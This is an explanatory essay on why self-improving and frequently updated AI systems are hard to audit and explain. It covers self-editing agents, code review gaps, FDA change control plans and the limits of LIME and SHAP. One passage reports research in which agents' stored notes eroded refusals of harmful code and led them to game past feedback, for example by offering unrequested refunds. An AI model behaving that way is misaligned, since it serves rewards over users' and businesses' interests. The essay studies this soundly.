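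Some successors address this problem directly. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) points out that in earlier systems each change rests on one agent's attempt at one task. Its system compares results across tasks and lines of descent, as in Mendel's breeding experiments, to isolate the effects that an agent passes on. It reports strong coding performance. Such comparisons could also give developers better evidence about what each edit does. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of the whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a proof that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has to approximate the measure, so the justification for an update is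 again empirical.

Other successors make the record harder to keep. The survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works, so a developer would need to save versions in the middle of a task to keep a full history. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as making the modification procedure editable too, with reported gains across several domains. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not edit them. If a system can edit its update procedure, a developer who describes that procedure has to give the date on which the description applied.

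### The model behind the code

Even a complete history of the program covers only part of the decision rule. The program provides tools and instructions, but the language model's output determines how the agent uses them at each step. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes this division in the Darwin Gödel Machine, treating the agents' code and the archive as the changing state and the calls to the model as an outside resource.

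Zhang and colleagues tested how much the model matters by running the same programs with different models. The best agent in the table came from the search on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | Language model | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
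| Polyglot | o3-mini (used to test agents in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The three models score within 4 points of each other on SWE-bench when they all run the first agent's program, but up to 26.5 points apart when they all run the best agent's program. On Polyglot, edits that more than doubled o3-mini's score added only a little over 1 point to the score of either version of Claude. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements carry over to other models, which the SWE-bench results support but the Polyglot results barely support.

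A programmer who had read every line of the final program could not have predicted these numbers, and could not generally say why the agent chose a particular repair for a bug. The log would show which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, but those choices came from the model's weights.

### Rice's theorem

Even without the language model, there would be a limit to what anyone could establish about the program in general. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, not of its text. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

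No checker can read every program a lender might use and always report correctly whether it can ever print "refuse". If one existed, it could also determine whether any program P finishes on any input x. A developer could write a new program that runs P on x, discards whatever P prints, and then prints "refuse". The new program would print "refuse" if P finished and nothing if P ran for ever, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P finishes on x. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program and input. By the same reasoning, no general procedure can decide whether a new version of a program will always give the same answers as the old one.

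The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. For example, anyone can verify that the lender's formula refuses some applicants. Engineers can also restrict themselves to simple kinds of code that software can fully analyse, although the Darwin Gödel Machine writes in Python, which can express any computation. Its runs had strict time limits, so every run was certain to end. A developer can always run the agent on another task and watch, but this only shows how it behaves on the tasks someone has tried. The theorem explains why developers of such agents rely on tests rather than a universal checker, though I expect that having too few people to read the code matters more in daily practice.

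### Who reads the code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Engineers there submit each code change as a pull request, which colleagues can read and comment on before the change takes effect. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

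The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total volume also grew, that is roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes. People left written comments on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the amount of code increased much faster. The median change also lengthened from 35 lines to 61.

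The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures are coarse and miss many defects. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. But explaining a change takes more than working code. If nobody read the change when it went in, the company has to reconstruct its purpose when somebody asks about it.

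Anthropic reports a similar shift in its own work. In May 2026, its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and automatic tools also produced some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Because the reviewer comes from the same family of models that writes the code, it may miss the same errors. All these figures come from Anthropic itself.

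Engineers at both companies still direct the work, so neither codebase is a self-updating tool like the Darwin Gödel Machine. But if companies struggle to read code that their own engineers requested, they will hardly keep up with an agent that edits itself continuously. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people can't interpret. Unread code still has an advantage over weights because someone can read it later, if the dispute is important enough to pay for the time.

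### Agents that change only their notes

Some agents change only their stored notes, not their weights or code. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how such notes affect an agent's behaviour. They call self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution".

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder worked through SWE-bench, a set of ordinary software repair tasks, for three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes but only 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights were the same throughout. The comparison shows that the notes as a whole caused the change, but not which notes did so or how.

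In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of actions and customer feedback from past conversations, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had earned good feedback before, even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a customer service agent whose records link refunds to high ratings may start offering refunds that nobody asked for. This resembles the reward hacking in Composer, except that no training takes place. The hand-written histories make the test somewhat artificial, but the researchers saw similar results when they simulated whole conversations.

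A manager who read the refund notes one by one might find nothing wrong with any of them, since each would accurately record that a customer had received a refund and was pleased. The trouble comes from the model's inference from all the notes together, which is not written down anywhere. The developer can at least experiment easily by deleting some of the notes and repeating the request. Deleting all of them should restore the original behaviour, since the weights never changed, but the agent would also lose everything useful it had learned.

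## Medical devices that change after approval

A company that sells diagnostic software in the United States first needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas the maker of a coding agent can release a new version whenever it likes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use, so the company generally has to apply again to change it. This approach suits devices that stay the same, such as hip implants, better than a model that could learn from every new patient.

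In 2019, the FDA proposed a way round this, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. A company includes a predetermined change control plan in its device application, which sets out the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without applying again. The company has to explain its updates before they exist, whereas OpenAI explained its April update only after withdrawing it.

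### What the plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The agency reissued the guidance in August 2025, and its summary of the new edition lists the same three.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects afterwards. The FDA wants a small number of specific, testable changes, so a general promise to improve the model is not enough.

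The modification protocol covers the methods. The company explains where new data will come from and how it will keep the test cases away from the model's developers. It states what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift, what pass marks a new version must reach, and how users will hear about the change. If a version fails and the company can't resolve the cause, it records the failure and does not release the change.

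The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect on the device.

The company should also state whether software will make the changes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, or a person will review or decide something during the process. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex, and it suggests that companies limit how far such updates can go. The company can also choose between global changes, which reach every copy of the device, and local changes, which adapt a copy to one hospital or even one patient. For local changes, it should say which conditions justify the difference.

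The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that plans are optional. But a company with an authorised plan must follow it. If it departs from the plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can go as far as seizing it. The FDA does not review the device again after changes that follow the plan.

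### An intensive-care monitor

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a model detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan also limits how much sensitivity, the share of real episodes of instability that the software detects, may fall.

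The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most 2 percentage points. If the manufacturer tests a new version on 1,000 episodes, chance can easily shift the measured rate by almost 2 points in either direction. A version that detected 890 of them would fail because its true rate could plausibly be below 88%. The limit applies to the difference from the original device. If each version only had to come within 2 points of the one before, five updates could lower the detection rate to 80% without any version failing its test. The FDA recommends comparing every new version with both the original and its immediate predecessor.

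The FDA describes two possible outcomes. In one, the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and passes the sensitivity test. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users, documents the change and does not need to apply again. In the other, retraining leaves both rates unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but must first submit a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

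Nobody planned this new ability, and the manufacturer discovered it by watching the model's outputs. The FDA's procedure deals sensibly with the risk, but it doesn't require anyone to find out which data gave the model this ability or which signals it now relies on. After the successful update, the manufacturer can also report that false alarms fell without knowing which patterns no longer trigger them. Even if sensitivity stays the same, the monitor may make different decisions than before. If both versions detect 900 of 1,000 episodes, the new one could miss up to 100 that the old one would have caught, and catch as many that the old one missed.

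In the guidance's appendix, the FDA asks whether the manufacturer will run stored patient data through the updated model, share the new results, and tell people about clinically meaningful differences. This is only a question for manufacturers to consider, but it comes closer to what an individual patient might want to know. A company that did all this could tell a patient that the new version gave them a different result from the old one, even if it could not explain why.

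### How many devices have a plan?

*AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, reports that the FDA had authorised over 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives 692 for 2023, so the total more than doubled in about three years. Change control plans have spread much more slowly. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, which found that most manufacturers of such devices were not using plans between 2023 and 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* states that 10.2% of new clearances included a plan by 2025, but that figure comes from a consultancy, Innolitics, and is at best a rough guide.

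Devices that learn continuously in use must be rarer still, if any exist. According to *AEGIS*, devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and even a change within an authorised plan requires controlled validation. In all six of the FDA's hypothetical examples, the manufacturer itself retrains or extends the model.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update that followed the same pattern, a new version of Fibresolve, which is software that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The developers retrained a locked model under an authorised plan and ensured that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The developers also checked that it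 was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. Fibresolve moved from one locked model to another, much as GPT-4o did, but under stricter rules.

### The same findings, a different answer

Users still face update opacity when a model is locked between updates. In Hatherley's example, a doctor receives different diagnoses for matching patients before and after an update. This could happen even if the device's manufacturer followed its plan exactly.

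The doctor who receives different diagnoses at two hospitals could be in the same position, because another of the FDA's examples would create such a difference. In it, software recommends settings for a ventilator, a machine that helps patients breathe. The manufacturer retrains the model to suit individual sites for patients with a particular disorder, and installs the new version only at those sites. It also revises the labelling to tell users how the model accounts for local experience and for how common the disorder is there.

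Such a difference may be justified. If a disease is much more common in one town, a patient there with the same symptoms is more likely to have it. But Hatherley notes that two copies can also diverge because they learned from identical data in a different order. A doctor who sees only the two outputs cannot tell which of these caused the difference.

Updates also cause a problem for long-time users, who have learned from experience when to rely on a tool and when to overrule it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that an update can disrupt this understanding and sharply reduce the combined accuracy of person and tool. Hatherley reports that accuracy eventually returns to its earlier level as users get to know the new version.

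This can happen even when the update improves the tool. In a made-up example, half of a doctor's patients are under 60, and without the tool, the doctor correctly diagnoses 85% of patients, whatever their age. The tool's old version is excellent for younger patients and poor for older ones, so the doctor has learned to follow it only for patients under 60.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All patients |
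|---|---|---|---|
| Old version alone | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| New version alone | 80% | 98% | 89% |
| Doctor with the old version | 98% | 85% | 91.5% |
| Doctor with the new version, same habits | 80% | 85% | 82.5% |
| Doctor with the new version, new habits | 85% | 98% | 91.5% |

The tool improves by 10 points, but the doctor's results get worse by 9. Until the doctor notices the change, patients would be better off if the doctor ignored the tool. Once the doctor adapts, the results only return to their level before the update. A test of the model alone would show only the improvement, so only a test with users could reveal the drop. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether they can test a change adequately on stored data or need users to take part.

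Hatherley argues that recovery may take longer if users can't see how the model's reasoning has changed. This is plausible, but users may only need to know where the model has improved or worsened, which is much easier to find out than why it changed.

### Remedies for update opacity

Hatherley examines three remedies designed for changes between versions. One is a bi-factual explanation, which compares two real cases. A doctor might ask why the current version diagnosed one patient with condition y when an earlier version diagnosed a similar patient with z from the same findings. Most research on explanation has compared a real case with an imaginary one.

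The lender's model allows an exact answer. The applicant with income 4 and debt 2 lost about 0.212 points through the update. The lower weight on income accounts for 0.185 of this loss (87%), the weight on debt for 0.018 and the constant for 0.009. For a neural network, such a breakdown would generally be only approximate, and Hatherley fears that it would make users overconfident and give busy doctors even more to take in.

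Developers could also issue an update card with each new version. It would report the new accuracy, changes in the mix of patients in the training data, known biases and limits, and any general shift in the tool's behaviour, such as diagnosing a certain condition more readily. The FDA already recommends that the labelling describe the changes made, the data behind them and the device's current performance, and suggests a version history as one way to keep users informed.

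Hatherley considers update cards impractical for a tool that changes every other day, and Composer changes almost five times a day. Software could fill in the figures, but nobody would read them all. He also doubts that general information about a model would help anyone interpret a change in its behaviour, which seems too pessimistic. In the example above, a one-line notice that accuracy had fallen to 80% for patients under 60 and risen to 98% for the rest would have prevented most of the harm. But the card would have to break down the results by age, and the developer may not know which groups matter to a particular doctor.

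The third remedy restricts the update itself. Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility of a new version with an old one as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the old version is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 850. If the new version keeps all 800 and corrects 50 old errors, C is 1. If all 150 of its errors fall among the cases the old version got right, C is 650/800, or about 0.81. Both updates improve accuracy equally, but the second introduces 150 new errors that users of the old version would not expect.

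Developers can aim for a high C, but Bansal and colleagues found that this tends to reduce the gain in accuracy, which was the reason for updating. The score also requires a known right answer for each case, which doctors may lack. Hatherley's example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that has no universally agreed definition or diagnostic test. The score also counts all cases equally. For the doctor in the table, C would be fairly high, between 0.86 and 0.89, even though nearly all the new errors affect younger patients, for whom the doctor follows the tool without question. Even a perfect score would mean only that the new version had made no new mistakes in the test, and would not explain anything.

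### Can reliability replace explanation?

Until better remedies exist, Hatherley thinks, when the stakes are high it will often be best to use a model simple enough for its users to follow. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also favour such models but point out that for images, text and other data with many variables, developers may be unable to find a simple model that performs as well. In such cases, they argue, people can trust a model without understanding it. Doctors and patients have relied on paracetamol for decades, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust a medicine largely because it has passed trials and they trust the institutions that approve it.

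Understanding a rule also doesn't guarantee trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, otherwise fair rule for allocating donor organs that cuts a person's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. People who understood this rule completely would trust it less.

Under a theory called computational reliabilism, whether to believe a computer's output depends on how reliable the computer is. In the version by Durán and Formanek that Hatherley quotes, a person is justified in basing a belief on the output of a reliable computer simulation. Evidence of reliability includes sound design and maintenance, and the use of established science. If a doctor and a tool disagree, the doctor should follow the more reliable judgment. The theory implies that a doctor can accept a diagnosis that changes after an update if the new version has passed demanding tests. A change control plan would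 then provide most of what the doctor needs, even without explaining the change.

Hatherley replies that it is often unclear whether the doctor or the tool is more reliable. Claims that AI outperforms doctors have typically proved exaggerated or misleading under closer scrutiny. A tool may also be more accurate than doctors across a whole country but less accurate in one community or for patients with one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prioritize either comparison. This reply could weaken as tools improve, since a good enough tool would be more accurate in every comparison. His other reply will hold up longer. Patients depend on how well the doctor and the tool perform together, and a more reliable tool can make that joint performance worse, as it does in the table.

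The comparison with paracetamol also assumes that the product stays the same. A tablet sold today has the same active ingredient as those in the trials, while an updated model may have learned a different rule. Testing every version, as Fibresolve's developers did, largely answers this objection. The objection would be much harder to answer for a tool that learned from every patient because, as Jenkins and colleagues observed, each version could be tested on only one case.

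Babic and colleagues require a moral justification as well as reliability. They distinguish the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that count in its favour. In the United States, an appeal judge normally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether they were the trial judge's real motives. Similarly, a patient who is low on the waiting list for a kidney should hear why that position is fair, given each patient's need, chance of a successful transplant and expected survival. An approximate account of the model's calculation would not show that the position is fair. On this view, a developer could justify a decision without being able to interpret any of the model's weights.

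Updates make justification harder. Babic and colleagues discuss a flu outbreak in which doctors treat the sickest patients first, then find that this has produced a racial imbalance and switch to treating the poorest first. They argue that even if the final totals look balanced, the doctors should at least be open about the switch and their reason for it, and that the reason may itself need justifying. The doctors knew they had changed their rule, but retraining could change a model's rule without anyone noticing. To justify the change, the developer would first have to discover what the update had changed, which the appeal to justification was supposed to make unnecessary.

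### The comparison with human experts

Babic and colleagues also say the human mind is much like a black box, since people often don't know the true causes of their own decisions. This strengthens the objection that it is a double standard to demand explanations of software when experts change their minds without explaining why. Hatherley also replies that unexplained changes do harm wherever they occur. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left doctors confused and distrustful. If there is a double standard, the remedy may be to expect more of human experts.

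Hatherley also points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion instead of looking carefully for other information. Many users will assume that the latest version of a tool is the best, though they might question a colleague's odd change of mind.

The appeal judge's approach suggests why questioning an expert is useful even if the expert's answers are unreliable. A doctor who now recommends surgery for patients she used to treat with drugs can point to a new clinical trial. The trial may not be what changed her mind, but a colleague can read it and judge whether it supports surgery for this patient. The manufacturer of an updated tool can say that the new version did better on 1,000 test cases. That is a good reason to prefer it overall, but it applies equally to patients whose diagnosis the update corrected and to those whose diagnosis it made wrong.

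## A refused loan explained by the weight of each factor

Feature attribution is a popular way to explain a single decision, whereas test results describe a tool's decisions as a whole. It gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the output, so a lender could tell a refused applicant how much of the refusal came from income and how much from debt. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, can work without looking inside the model, just by feeding it cases and recording the outputs. In principle, they can therefore explain a huge neural network as easily as a formula.

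The lender's model is a good test of these methods because anyone can read its rule without them, which makes it easy to check what each method's answer means. The refused applicant earns £30,000 and owes £20,000, which gives a score of −1, below the lender's minimum of 0.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the idea that even a very complicated rule may be almost straight in the immediate neighbourhood of one case. The software works as follows:

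1. It makes many altered copies of the case, for instance with slightly different incomes and debts. For a text, it leaves out words, and for an image, it greys out patches.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the real case.
4. It fits a simple model to the outputs, usually a linear one with only a few inputs, and counts the nearby copies most.

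The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and z stands for each altered copy. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of about 0.37, while a copy at distance 3 has a weight of about 0.0001 and hardly counts. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues use to rule out explanations with more than a chosen number of inputs.

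For the lender, raising the applicant's income to 4 changes the score from −1 to 0, and lowering the debt to 1 instead changes it to 0.5. Because all the copies fit a linear rule exactly, LIME recovers the true weights, 1 for income and −1.5 for debt, at any width.

The width of the neighbourhood matters when the lender's rule is not a straight line. Suppose another lender uses the same formula but ignores any income above £40,000. For an applicant with £30,000, a narrow neighbourhood still gives income a coefficient of 1. If the software instead gives equal weight to incomes of £10,000, £20,000 and so on up to £50,000, the best straight line has a coefficient of 0.8. The explanation therefore depends on a setting that the applicant never sees, and it may also depend on which copies the software happens to generate. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting process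 has several sources of uncertainty.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the rule bends sharply even close to the case. The software can at least measure and report how well the line fits the copies. The features used in the explanation can also be too crude. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will show that it relies on the colour of the whole picture.

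### SHAP

LIME describes how the score would change near the applicant. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead divides up the gap between the applicant's score and the score of some comparison case. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group of players has earned together. The contribution of factor i is

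φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The terms have these meanings:

- n is the number of factors.
- S is a set of factors that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum covers every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's output when the factors in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the comparison values.
- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is therefore the effect of switching factor i from the comparison value to the applicant's.
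- The fraction with the factorials is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

The software switches the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect. The comparison is often a set of past cases, and v(S) is then an average over them.

Suppose the average borrower has an income of 4 and a debt of 1, which gives a score of 1.5. The applicant scores 2.5 points lower. Income and debt can be considered in only two orders.

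| Order of switching | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1.5 to 0.5, or −1.0 | 0.5 to −1, or −1.5 |
| Debt first | 0 to −1, or −1.0 | 1.5 to 0, or −1.5 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The order doesn't affect this score, because the formula adds the two factors. It does affect how much each factor changes the estimated probability of repayment, which is 81.8% for the average borrower and 26.9% for the applicant. The lower income reduces the probability by 19.5 percentage points if it comes first and 23.1 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, −21.3 points. The SHAP value for debt is −33.6 points, and the two values together account for the full 54.9-point gap. With 20 factors there are over a million possible sets of factors, so the software usually has to estimate the values from a sample of them.

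Lundberg and Lee justify this procedure by three properties. The contributions add up to the gap they explain (local accuracy). A missing factor gets a contribution of 0 (missingness). If the model changes so that a factor's effect stays the same or grows in every combination of the other factors, its contribution does not fall (consistency). Among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties. This theorem applies only after somebody has decided what to compare the applicant with, so it does not make SHAP the one correct answer.

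### Compared with whom?

For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, the formula reduces to the factor's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison value. This makes it easy to try other comparison values.

| Comparison case | Income | Debt | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average borrower (income 4, debt 1) | −1.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Typical approved borrower (income 5, debt 1) | −2.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
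| Borrower with the same income and no debt (income 3, debt 0) | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |

The applicant, the model and the decision are the same in every row, but a letter based on the first row would give debt as the main reason for the refusal, and one based on the second would give income. In the third row, income contributes nothing, although another £10,000 of income would have raised the score to 0 and secured the loan.

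All three rows are correct because they answer different questions. The first explains why the applicant scored below the average borrower, and the second why the applicant scored below the people the lender usually accepts. The second seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, but the lender must still decide whether "typical" refers to this month or this year, and to one branch or the whole country. The mathematics does not determine the comparison, but the lender can state it in the letter. For example, it can truthfully write, "Compared with our average borrower, your debt lowered your score more than your income did." Unless the lender names the comparison, "debt was the main reason" has no definite meaning.

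### When the methods disagree

LIME and SHAP can disagree even about this tiny model. LIME gives debt the larger coefficient, while SHAP attributes more of the refusal to income when the applicant is compared with a typical approved borrower. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers. They cared whether the methods gave the same top factors, in the same order and with the same sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

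Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on eight models and four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and another, German Credit, has 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, perhaps because more factors allow more rankings. They disagreed severely on news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top words the same rank and sign. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored whole regions of the picture, but two other methods that scored single pixels produced almost unrelated rankings.

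To see how people choose between conflicting explanations, the researchers showed 25 participants from universities and companies five pairs each. When the participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in two thirds of the cases where it was an option. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Relying on intuition is risky because a model that has learned something absurd ought to produce an explanation that looks wrong, and a developer who prefers the more plausible explanation may discard the only warning.

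The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners either rely on arbitrary rules of thumb or don't know how to resolve disagreements. That figure is based on only 14 people, who said they had met the problem at work. Two of them used some measure of faithfulness to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, and treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can adjust. A lender would then have fewer conflicting explanations for a refusal, but agreement is weak evidence that an explanation is correct if the methods share a weakness.

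### What a contribution cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, both have such a weakness. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the comparison case to the real one. Increasing a factor that has a positive contribution does not always raise the score, though people often assume it does. In a made-up example, two lenders award points for the number of credit cards an applicant holds.

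| Number of cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from lender A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Points from lender B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For an applicant with three cards, compared with somebody who has none, SHAP gives a contribution of +2 at both lenders. A fourth card would lower the applicant's score by a point at lender A and raise it by a point at lender B. Nobody could predict either change from the contribution, which depends only on the difference in score between having three cards and having none.

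The theorem extends this to all methods that are complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the gap, and linear, meaning that a factor that acts independently of the others gets the same contribution as it would alone. Suppose somebody uses such a contribution to judge whether a factor raises or lowers the score near a particular case. Let a be the chance of a right answer when the factor raises the score and b the chance when it lowers it, each for the least favourable model. Then a + b cannot exceed 1, and a coin toss already gives a sum of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by keeping the model's behaviour near the case fixed and changing it further away to give the contribution any value they like.

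This requires a model that can bend in this way, as neural networks can. It doesn't apply to the lender's linear model, where dividing a factor's contribution by its distance from the comparison gives its weight exactly, as long as that distance isn't 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, which were not built to defeat SHAP, on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked the explanations of 20 cases against the networks' behaviour. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On some tabular datasets, LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained did much better, but no method did well on images.

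Anyone with access to the model can find out what a change would do more simply, by making the change and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten inputs. This test raises no false alarms and detects more than 90% of real sensitivities, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. A developer could run it on a saved version of the model long after the decision, but an applicant who has only the letter could not.

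### Two factors that carry the same information

Correlated inputs create a different obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with such inputs, no ranking of factors can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that several models can be about equally accurate yet give the factors different importance. Its central argument takes four lines, and the paper includes a version that software has checked.

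Suppose a lender records both the salary that applicants declare and the money their employers pay into their bank accounts, and the two figures are nearly always the same. One model gives salary a weight of 0.9 and deposits 0.1, and another does the reverse, but they make practically identical decisions. A faithful explanation must rank salary first for one model and deposits first for the other, so it is not stable across equally good models. The lender could treat the two factors as tied, or combine them into one called income. That would be sensible here, but the ranking would no longer show which factor had more weight in the model.

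### When the lender and the applicant want different things

These choices matter less if everyone wants the same outcome. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. An engineer debugging a model, or a company developing a cancer detector with the doctors who will use it, benefits from the most revealing explanation. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has reason to prefer one that is hard to contest. The supplier of an explanation can also manipulate it, but Bordt and colleagues argue that the problem would exist even without such manipulation, because a procedure that looks honest leaves so much to the supplier's discretion.

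The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the set of comparison cases. Bordt and colleagues show how much each choice can matter. On one dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines the results of many decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. In a toy example with two groups of people, changing the comparison from one group to everybody moved almost all the credit from one factor to another. SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same classifier trained on random labels, so a reader can't judge from how an explanation looks whether the model has learned anything.

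Bordt and colleagues conclude that even an honest bank could not disclose the one true reason for a complicated model's decision, because no single true reason exists. An outside examiner can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model only by running the model. An examiner who can do that, they argue, would do better to ignore the explanations and test the model directly for problems such as discrimination between groups.

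This is persuasive for an examiner but less so for an applicant, who usually has no examiner to call on. A regulator could also limit the bank's discretion by prescribing the method and the comparison case in advance. The lender's model would then give exactly one answer. With a neural network, however, the bank could still choose among many equally accurate networks with different explanations. Prescribing a method would also not make its answers better at predicting the effect of a change in income.

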